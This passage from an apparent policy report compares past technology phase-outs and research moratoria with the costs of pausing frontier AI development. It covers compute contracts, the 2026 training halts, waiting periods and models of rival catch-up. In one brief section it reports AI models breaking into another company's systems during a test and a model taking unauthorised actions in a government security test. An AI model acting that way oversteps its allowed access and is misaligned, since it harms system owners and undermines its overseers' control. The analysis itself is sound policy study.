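The 2020 draft put the total at about $12 billion a year, which is above the top of the published range. A change this large between two versions of the same study suggests that the total depends heavily on modelling choices. But Jarvis and colleagues concluded in both versions that a policymaker would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures were worthwhile.

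Most of this cost is not a transfer cost as defined here, because a Germany that had never built reactors would probably also have burned a lot of coal in 2011. The estimate compares closing the reactors with keeping them, which is the comparison a government needs when deciding whether to leave a pathway. The payments to the owners are closer to a transfer cost. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion, partly for investments they had made because of the extension the government then withdrew.

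### Disputes about the German figures

*German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* argues that the nuclear phase-out sped up investment in renewable energy, which lowered its price worldwide. On this view, the claim that closing the reactors raised carbon emissions does not seem valid. Jarvis and colleagues' method would miss this benefit because they subtracted actual wind and solar output from demand before estimating what other plants would do. But Germany was already subsidising renewables before 2011, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth would have happened anyway.

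Estimates of the extra emissions differ widely. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a group that campaigns for nuclear power, puts them at 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026, along with about 24,000 premature deaths. *Nuclear phase-out* describes simulations by Knopf and colleagues in which running the reactors until 2038 would have avoided only 45 to 70 million tonnes. Those simulations compare orderly closures on different dates, with demand met as cheaply as possible in each case. WePlanet instead adds up the emissions from fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power since the closures began, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

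People also disagree about how to value a small chance of a disaster. Jarvis and colleagues multiply the damage from an accident by its probability, as in the two-period example. Someone who thinks a government should pay more than the average loss to avoid a catastrophe could accept all their figures on coal and still support the closures. More than 81% of Germans supported the closures in a 2015 survey, though many may not have known how much harm air pollution does.

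### Japan's shutdown and the return to nuclear power

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan's nuclear operators stopped the remaining reactors for routine inspections and did not get permission to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. The country burned more fossil fuel instead, much of it imported, and customers paid more for electricity.

*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) finds that halting production raised energy prices, which led people to use less energy and caused more deaths in very cold weather. This cost is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the individual victims.

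In an earlier draft, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) made a stronger claim, estimating that the price rise had caused more deaths than the accident itself. The abstract of the published article omits this comparison. Even if it is accurate, it cannot settle whether Japan should have closed the reactors, because the purpose of the shutdown was to prevent another accident. The deaths from the price rise should instead be compared with those that future accidents would have caused, which depends on how likely such accidents were.

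Some governments have since changed course again. Japan restarted its first reactor under stricter safety rules in August 2015, after the owner paid for safety improvements. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025. Germany, however, closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and the owners have been dismantling them.

The cost of returning to nuclear power depends largely on whether the old plants still exist. In 2024 the American company Constellation said it would spend about $1.6 billion to reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island that it had closed for financial reasons in 2019. This was not the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Once a reactor has been dismantled, the owner would have to build a new one, so a country that is unsure about a phase-out could save a lot by postponing demolition.

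### Why some reversals were easier

| | Sweden | Ozone | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Right-hand traffic, at least as good | Other chemicals, some harmful in new ways | Coal and imports at first | Fossil fuels, at a higher price |
| Who had to act | One country | Almost every country | One country | One country |
| Equipment given up early | About 1,000 buses | Some cooling equipment | Reactors licensed into the 2030s | Reactors, some later restarted |
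| Outsiders who gained | None | Few, because of trade limits | Foreign electricity suppliers | Fuel exporters |
| Time taken | 4 years from the vote | Since 1987, unfinished | 12 years, with 8 reactors closed at once | 14 months |
| Who paid | Vehicle owners | Customers, firms and the fund's donors | Customers, taxpayers and people breathing the smoke | Electricity customers |

The nuclear cases suggest that a sudden switch makes a government depend on whatever substitute is already available. Germany had coal plants ready in 2011 but could not build wind farms in two months. In simulations by Knopf and colleagues, closing all the reactors by 2015 instead of a few years later would have added 64 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Sweden could use its four years of preparation because it faced no immediate danger when parliament voted. A government that believes a technology may soon cause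 a disaster has a reason to accept a worse substitute.

The number of countries involved mattered less than what each could gain by refusing to switch. A Swedish driver who stayed on the left after everyone else had moved to the right would have risked a head-on collision. A country that kept making CFCs faced no similar pressure to switch and could have sold them cheaply to everyone else. The Montreal Protocol countered this incentive by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty and by paying poorer members to take part.

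Four cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, and they are not a random sample. All four governments completed the switch, and researchers found the results interesting enough to study. Many other proposed switches never happened. Popular Science reports that proposals to end the mismatch between cars and roads in countries such as Russia and Kyrgyzstan met widespread protests. Such attempts may have failed because switching would have cost more, in which case these four cases understate the usual cost of abandoning a technology. The sample also excludes moratoria on research, because they stop work before an industry has grown up around it.

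### What AI shares with these cases

AI has spread through the economy as electricity and refrigeration did, and many customers now rely on it. A serious accident could lead a government to act within weeks, as Fukushima did in Germany. But closing a reactor removes electricity that people are using, whereas a pause in frontier development would leave existing models running, so users would lose only future improvements. The German figures are therefore a better guide to withdrawing a model that hospitals and companies already use than to a pause. As in Germany, the harm from withdrawal would depend on the substitute, which might be an older model or one from a less careful company.

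A switch could follow the normal replacement of AI chips, as it did with many of Sweden's buses. That is harder with a reactor, which can run for decades. The lack of a substitute is a bigger problem. Chemical companies that gave up CFCs could sell the replacements, and some stood to profit from a ban. AI companies know of no way to reach the same capabilities without the dangers they fear, so a company that stops frontier development has nothing similar to sell.

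Rivals also gain more when another party holds back on AI than they did in any of these cases. Germany's neighbours sold it some electricity when it closed its reactors, but those sales did not give them the kind of lasting advantage that a lead in AI might. In this respect a joint pause resembles the ozone treaty more than Sweden's change of driving side, because each participant would still have a reason to cheat after everyone else had complied.

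Countries without leading AI companies might also ask for something in return for joining, as poorer countries did over CFCs. Richer countries could offer them cheap access to existing models. But the Multilateral Fund paid for equipment that the poorer countries then owned, while a country that accepted access to a foreign company's model would depend on that company to keep providing it.

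## Research moratoria: how they began, ended and what they left behind

Sweden, Germany and Japan abandoned things that people were already using. A research moratorium usually comes earlier, when there is less to convert or scrap. Stopping should therefore be easy, but restarting may be difficult because researchers change subject and opponents organise. Two of the five halts below, on nuclear tests and modified crops, affected technologies already in use.

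| Halt | What stopped | Length | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | American, Soviet and British test explosions | 2 years 10 months | At first one year, renewable if talks progressed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Two kinds of experiment | About 2 years, partly lifted after 7 months | A scientific conference, then guidelines |
| Modified crops, 1998–2004 | New approvals in the European Union | 5 years 7 months | Rules on labelling and tracing |
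| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Experiments to make one strain spread more easily among mammals | 1 year | At first 60 days |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | New US federal funding for certain virus experiments | 3 years 2 months | A new federal policy |

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they advised only caution. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg's group also called for a conference on the hazards, and three working groups then prepared assessments for it.

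The scientists agreed at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 that researchers should build containment into the plan for each experiment and match it to the estimated risk, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains. Most work could therefore resume under precautions, while the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. *Trust in Science* calls this a refinement and partial lifting of the ban. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

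The halt disrupted laboratories little, since they could do other experiments in the meantime, but the guidelines hindered some of them more. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its work on human insulin to Porton Down, a British military site, to get strict enough containment, and contamination with rat DNA ruined the experiment. The young company Genentech made human insulin first, using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover.

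NIH began relaxing the rules that same year as no evidence of harm appeared, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Human insulin from modified bacteria went on sale in 1982. The guidelines have lasted much longer than the halt. NIH did not propose replacing them until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) described a policy that would cover all biohazards but place fewer administrative requirements on low-risk research.

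### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958, when they began negotiating a test ban in Geneva. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year at a time if the talks made progress, especially on inspection. The talks made little progress, and at the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. From then on, the halt had no end date and no agreed condition for ending it.

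The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. It had clearly prepared in advance, because it carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

President Kennedy gave a reason for the delay in a speech that March. He argued that a free society cannot keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby in case another country breaks an agreement. He ruled out another moratorium without inspection. In the terms of the two-period example, the halt had raised $R$, the extra cost of a late start, and raised it more for the side that took the halt seriously.

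The moratorium probably did not reduce the total number of tests. The nuclear powers rushed to test before it began, with 116 explosions worldwide in 1958, and set a record of 178 in 1962, after it ended. Tests averaged about 74 a year from 1958 to 1962, even counting the moratorium years, compared with 55 in 1957. Testing was already increasing, so the moratorium may not have caused the rise. It did spare the world almost three years of fallout, and the negotiations continued. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all but underground tests.

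### Modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops after October 1998, though it never formally voted for a moratorium. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain.

The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and in May 2004 the European Commission approved a modified sweet corn for import as food, but not for planting. National governments still often failed to reach the majority needed to accept or reject a product, so the Commission had to decide. It has since approved dozens of modified crops for import, and European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported modified soya.

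Planting of modified crops in Europe never recovered. The only one that European farmers have grown for long is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt. The EU approved a modified potato in 2010, but its maker, BASF, withdrew it within two years, and a court later annulled the approval. In 2015 the EU let its members ban planting on their own territory, and more than half did. Farmers in Spain and Portugal planted about 110,000 hectares of the maize in 2019, out of some 190 million hectares of modified crops worldwide.

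The EU lost much of its capacity to develop new genetically modified crops. The number of field trials there fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2001, and in 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to the United States. The halt was not the only cause, because shoppers distrusted modified food and supermarkets were removing it from their shelves anyway. But a company that wanted to return after 2004 faced the same public hostility, and fewer trials were under way.

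### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research, as discussed here, alters a virus or other pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Researchers hope this work will help them recognise dangerous natural mutations before they cause a pandemic. The risk is that an altered pathogen escapes or someone copies it.

The first halt was voluntary. Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012 the lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the halt and ended it only after a year, by which time NIH had drafted rules for funding the research (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research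 Using Pathogens*).

The second halt followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, although none involved a deliberately enhanced virus. In October the U.S. government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy, which it hoped to do in less than a year. An agency head could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

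The process took more than three times as long as planned. The government had allowed six months for expert advice, but its advisory board took 19. Turning that advice into a policy took another year and a half, instead of the planned three months.

The pause affected only 21 projects, and 10 of them later received exemptions, Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the *New York Times*, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. NIH tried to move the others to experiments that the pause did not cover. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a record kept by the US health department's preparedness office, describes two projects whose funds went to other research in this way. Little of the money was wasted, but the original experiments were delayed for years. Reviewers had found both scientifically sound in 2013, and NIH released the funds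 for them in 2019.

Scientists also lost time. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported in December 2017 that the microbiologist Paul Duprex described colleagues whose work was in limbo and who spent much of their time justifying it. Nobody can say whether the experiments that were not run would have helped against a later outbreak.

The replacement policy required the health department to review any project likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Reviewers had to consider eight criteria, such as whether the benefits justified the risk and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out that researchers could always meet the safer-method criterion by asking a question that only a dangerous experiment could answer. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, would have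 preferred to see the reviews working before the pause ended.

Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four projects. It approved, with changes, the two that the pause had frozen, and refused to fund the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two. Epstein writes that the low number surprised people who had helped design the policy. In one survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either they misunderstood the definition or most of this research was not reviewed. The pause never ended for other federal departments, because none of them wrote the review policy that would have lifted it.

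### The pause returns

The unresolved dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory revived the argument about gain-of-function research. The government issued a broader oversight policy in May 2024. A year later President Trump overrode it with an executive order, and NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced that the agency would no longer accept applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In June NIH (2025) ended support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest.

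The new halt was much broader than the old one. Treatment Action Group, an American health advocacy organisation, counted more than 40 suspended awards in July 2025, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis, a bacterial disease. An NIH official had listed another 172 for possible suspension.

In July 2026 the administration made the ban on dangerous research permanent. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding research on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven results, such as drug resistance or a wider range of hosts, and the consequences for society could be serious. Agencies can fund projects that might come close to this line after an independent body has reviewed them. The 2025 suspension stays in force until that body exists and agencies have published their guidance.

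The deadline for agencies to publish guidance is also unclear, because the policy gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027, but NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives them 120, which ran out in mid-November 2026. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are so broad that they will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does not prohibit privately funded research. Prohibiting it would require further action, including new legislation.

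### Why some halts hardened

A defined exit helps, but it isn't always enough. European governments asked for labelling rules as their condition, and many kept opposing the crops after they got them. At Asilomar, the researchers who had paused their work wanted to resume it, and they largely wrote the conditions themselves. In Europe, the decision to restart lay with governments that had little to gain from it. These cases offer precedents both for expecting an AI pause to end and for doubting that it would.

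All three halts lasted much longer than first announced: the bird flu halt six times as long, the funding pause more than three times, and the nuclear halt, initially set for one year, nearly three times. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a company or government that budgets for a six-month halt should probably also work out what eighteen months would cost.

A halt can also prevent people from getting the evidence that would end it. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes this pattern in proposals to cool the planet by dispersing particles in the upper atmosphere. It notes that opponents object to experiments partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe, and that nobody has shown this because the experiments haven't been done. Waiting then has no quasi-option value, because it produces no new information.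 The recombinant DNA halt avoided this problem by letting lower-risk experiments continue.

AI Impacts adds that regulators expect blame if they approve something harmful but little credit if they approve something useful. This gives them a reason to keep a restriction after the evidence has changed. Even so, NIH relaxed its DNA guidelines within a few years.

### The stops that nobody remembers

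The famous moratoria are a biased sample. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but rarely hear of technologies that were considered and dropped. When they do, they tend to assume the technology would never have worked. For example, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began ended without a bomb. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper investigation.

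Some technologies stalled without a formal halt. Investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. A list of official moratoria would omit this case, although it lasted far longer than any of the five above.

Searching for cases of restraint creates the opposite bias, because the results may include technologies that failed for ordinary reasons. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but weak batteries are at least as plausible an explanation. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks more narrowly for cases in which somebody could have expected a large gain but held back because of harm to others. The group is unsure how strong the temptation was in the three cases it has studied (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately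 infect volunteers). Society might have gained hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but it is unclear who could have captured that value, so the temptation could have been closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion. AI Impacts has not investigated the cases on the longer list in its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which includes modified crops.

Neither collection can therefore show how often attempts at restraint succeed, because nobody has counted the failures in the same way. Both are also unreliable guides to how long halts last, because an average can include only the halts that have ended, which leaves out the most durable.

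Maas does not expect AI to be easy to give up. Countries and companies have tended to give up technologies that needed many years of work, might never pay off and had no profitable uses along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they build the next.

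## Stopping frontier development: money, chips and staff

A company that stops frontier development can keep selling its existing models, but it has to keep paying for computing power, because AI companies sign contracts for it years in advance. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed $1.3 trillion to future leases, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion to equipment, energy and other orders, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

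The count includes some spending unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware. It leaves out existing leases and debt, according to *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put the largest technology companies' expected spending for 2026 alone at $745 billion.

AI developers have made similar promises. Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $71 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, and about half the total is due after 2030.

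These totals are a poor measure of the transfer cost, because a company that cannot cancel a contract has to pay whether or not it trains another model. EconoTimes notes that some of Anthropic's agreements may require payment even for capacity it does not use. Other contracts may be cheaper to leave. For example, a hypothetical company that pays $1 billion a month and has 30 months left on its contract would owe $3 billion instead of $30 billion if it could cancel with three months' notice.

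### Other work for research chips

Stopping frontier development would free a large share of an AI developer's chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, so research and development took about four fifths of the total (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

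The company could use the freed chips to serve more customers. It took in $16.28 billion over those six months, or nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on computing for customers. It could not expect the same return on five times the capacity, because it would probably have to cut prices to find enough buyers. But demand was growing fast, with revenue up 1,300% on a year earlier, so customers might soon use up the spare capacity.

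A company could also rent its chips to someone else. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents computing power to Anthropic for about $15 billion a year, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. It expects to sign more such contracts. But Anthropic agreed to that price during a boom, and a company renting out chips after an industry-wide stop would probably get less.

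An invented example shows how the cost depends on these other uses. Suppose a company has a cluster, a large group of chips that work together, which cost $10 billion and will last five years. A cluster of the same size designed for customers would earn $2 billion a year, just enough to cover its price. Research uses 80% of the company's cluster. When the cluster is two years old, the company stops frontier development and spends $0.2 billion on adapting the research chips. They then earn 70% of what chips designed for customers would have earned. The transfer cost is

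$$K=s\,\frac{P}{L}\,(L-a)(1-v)+F=0.8\times 2\times 3\times 0.3+0.2=1.64$$

in billions of dollars. Here $P$ is the cluster's price, $L$ its useful life and $a$ its age in years. The research share is $s$, the value in other use is $v$, and $F$ is the cost of adapting the chips.

| Situation | Age of the cluster | Value in other use | Transfer cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company stops | 2 years | 70% | $1.64 billion |
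| One company stops later | 4 years | 70% | $0.68 billion |
| All companies stop at once | 2 years | 30% | $3.56 billion |
| Nobody wants the capacity, so the company does not adapt it | 2 years | 0% | $4.8 billion |

In the first case, the transfer cost is about a sixth of the cluster's price. A joint stop protects a company from losing its lead but makes its chips less valuable, because every other company is looking for customers at the same time.

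The calculation leaves out the profits that the research might have brought. These can be very large, but losing them is a cost of the new strategy rather than of the switch, because a company that had never taken up frontier development would have gone without them too.

### Paying the bills during a stop

A company can face a modest transfer cost and still run out of money. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, but it has to pay $71 billion in the year to September 2027. If it stopped improving its models while rivals continued, customers could move to a better product.

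If its customers stayed, Anthropic could probably cover its costs for some time. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, which implies about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year. That would nearly cover the computing bill but leave nothing for salaries. However, the company raised $81 billion by selling shares in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around low growth, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, which is different from planning for the loss of customers to a rival.

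Some of these investments may fail even without a pause. Stanciuc notes that Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are spending more cash than they bring in, and that the research firm Gartner has warned that much of the industry's spending may never pay off. Counting every loss after a pause as a cost of the pause would therefore overstate that cost.

### The wider economy

A halt to frontier development might not end the building boom, because companies also build data centres to serve customers. If construction did stop, equipment and energy suppliers would also take losses, since they are counting on the orders in Bloomberg's tally.

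A sudden stop could also unsettle financial markets. In November 2026 the Nasdaq share index fell by 3.8%, its largest November loss since 2008. 정 (2026), in the South Korean news report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, lists among the causes doubts about the returns on AI investment, uncertainty about the chipmaker Nvidia's management and a possible rise in interest rates. A government that wanted a stop could announce it early to give investors time to adjust, but companies might then rush to finish their training runs first.

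### The training halts of 2026

Leading AI companies halted some of their training in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The pause came after several OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. When OpenAI published the statement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

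OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This is mostly not a transfer cost, because OpenAI would also have needed that computing power if it had monitored its models this closely from the start. The engineering work is closer to a transfer cost, because OpenAI had to go through its existing research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and move many of them to more isolated systems.

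Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks the same summer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents. In one, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the two companies' pauses were a good first step, but that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted companies to use the extra time to build them.

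On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining so that it could improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. Rojas notes that it does not affect the models already on sale, so customers lost nothing immediately. Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress, and research moratoria that began with short deadlines suggest that an extension is a real possibility.

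Anthropic has not said how much the delay cost, but a rough upper limit can be estimated from its accounts. In the first half of the year, it spent about $2.2 billion on research computing every six weeks. If all those chips had stood idle during the delay, it would have wasted that much, or more if spending has risen since. The actual waste is probably far smaller, because only pretraining stopped and other research can use the same chips. The delay also means that work on the next model starts later, and the company may lose income if that model goes on sale later too.

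### How much delay each measure buys

A company can slow down in ways that cost about the same but have very different effects. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats pacing as control over when developers build AI above a given level of capability. By that measure, postponing a training run achieves little if the rest of the research continues.

Amodei proposes a waiting period instead. A company that develops a model significantly more capable than its predecessors could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the period. The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own.

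Under this definition, a company could sell the new model during the wait and keep all its chips busy. But its research would slow, perhaps considerably, because its engineers would have to use an older model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

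In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

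Lifland's single estimate for Anthropic's postponed pretraining is that it delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two weeks of postponement. The effect is small because research continued in the meantime. A waiting period applies again to each new model, so the delays can add up. This may explain why the later milestone moves by more than the length of a single wait.

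All these figures are medians from wide ranges of possible results, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of postponing pretraining. The estimate for the longer waiting period is probably too high, because it assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could make many small improvements without triggering a wait. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule while AI takes over more and more of the research, but the company has so far adopted it only as an experiment.

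A halt can also have benefits besides the time it gains. If six weeks of work on security stopped a rival from stealing the next model's weights, the postponement could be worth much more than two or three days. A waiting period might also give researchers time to find a dangerous flaw before the model helps build its successor. Lifland's estimates do not measure either benefit.

Lifland welcomes waiting periods but considers 60 to 90 days too short. The AI Futures Project has elsewhere suggested nine months. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small without a pause.

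### Staff and investors

When Anthropic moves staff to alignment, security and similar work, it pays the same salaries but gives up some of the products and models they would have built. It had moved dozens of technical employees before its November announcement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others are now moving, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Another 150 or so product engineers had moved to security work since April.

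Some engineers may leave if they can no longer work on the strongest models, and a rival that has not stopped would want to hire them. The resignations that Nolan describes, however, were over AI safety concerns. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic for this reason and later spoke at a protest outside its offices, and several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company. Amodei argues that responsible practices help to attract staff, and that other companies become interested in those practices when they lose candidates to a company that has them. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, so it is unclear whether a long stop would lose a company more people than it attracted.

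Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, adding about $190 billion to its market value. Nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay. One report mentions the view that the safety measures had increased confidence in the company, but it also points to bargain hunters, who bought after the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before. Other technology shares rose that day too, with Alphabet up 7.4%, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

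The reaction is a poor guide to a longer stop. Investors may have concluded that six weeks would hardly affect the company's sales. They could respond very differently to a two-year halt, because much of an AI company's share price depends on models it hasn't built yet.

### The price of a stop and the size of the risk

The largest loss from a long stop may be the delay of AI's public benefits, which would not appear in any company's accounts. Amodei expects AI to bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. If a stop delayed a successful cancer drug by a year, people would die whom the drug could have saved. Existing models would still help with research, so the loss would depend on how much better their successors would have been, which nobody knows.

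People who favour a stop reply that even a very high cost is small compared with the possible harm. Suppose a stop cost the world $1 trillion and could prevent a catastrophe that would destroy one year of global output, or about $100 trillion. The stop would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If it cost $10 trillion, it would have to lower the chance by more than ten points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a far smaller reduction would be enough.

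The argument depends on whether a stop lowers the risk. Someone who expects a less careful developer to take the lead may think that stopping alone achieves nothing or makes matters worse, so even a cheap stop would be a waste. This is one of Amodei's objections to a pause. A more precise cost estimate would not settle that disagreement, because the two sides differ mainly about the effect on risk.

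The cost matters more to a company deciding by itself. It would bear most of the cost of stopping, while nearly all the benefit of a lower risk would go to people who are neither its shareholders nor its customers. A company could therefore refuse to stop even if it agreed with every estimate of the danger and the benefit to the world far exceeded the cost.

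## Holding a pause and ending it: rivals, growing compute and restarting

A government can require every developer in its country to stop, so that no company has to stop alone. But foreign developers may continue, which would leave the country in the same position as a company that stopped by itself. The cost of a pause also changes while it lasts, because rivals catch up and the stock of chips grows. Ending the pause is another change of strategy and has its own transfer cost.

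### How long a halted leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. As in Gan's scenario for a single company, the leader needs 18 months at full speed to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods.

Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. Let $G_0$ be the gap at the start, $\delta$ the share that diffusion closes each month and $a$ the speed of the follower's own research. If $a$ is constant, the follower catches up after

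$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. In the main example, where research also speeds up over time, the follower needs 12 months to make up its six-month lag.

Those 12 months are an assumption. The AI Futures Project judged that catching up would take about a year, and Gan chose a diffusion rate to match. That rate implies that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion, a share nobody has measured. In the simpler version with constant $a$, the share would be 94% if the follower were four months behind and 58% if eight months behind.

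The leader can also slow down without stopping. At the same level of capability, the leader's research at full speed is more than seven times as fast as the follower's own research. Quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles its speed, so the leader could stay ahead with less than 1% of its computing power in capability research, instead of the half it uses at full speed. But the lowest share that works leaves almost no margin, because the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, in month 47.

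If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe in this scenario is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves the freed computing power to safety research, the chance falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%. The follower's participation matters more in a longer pause, because a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months. A joint pause can continue, and after 24 months it lowers the risk to 7%.

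These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the other country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% with a 24-month joint pause, compared with 99% in a race.

### Why a joint pause becomes harder to keep

In a joint pause, the capability gap stays the same but both countries keep adding chips. A follower that secretly resumes late in the pause therefore has more computing power than one that does so on the first day. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years.

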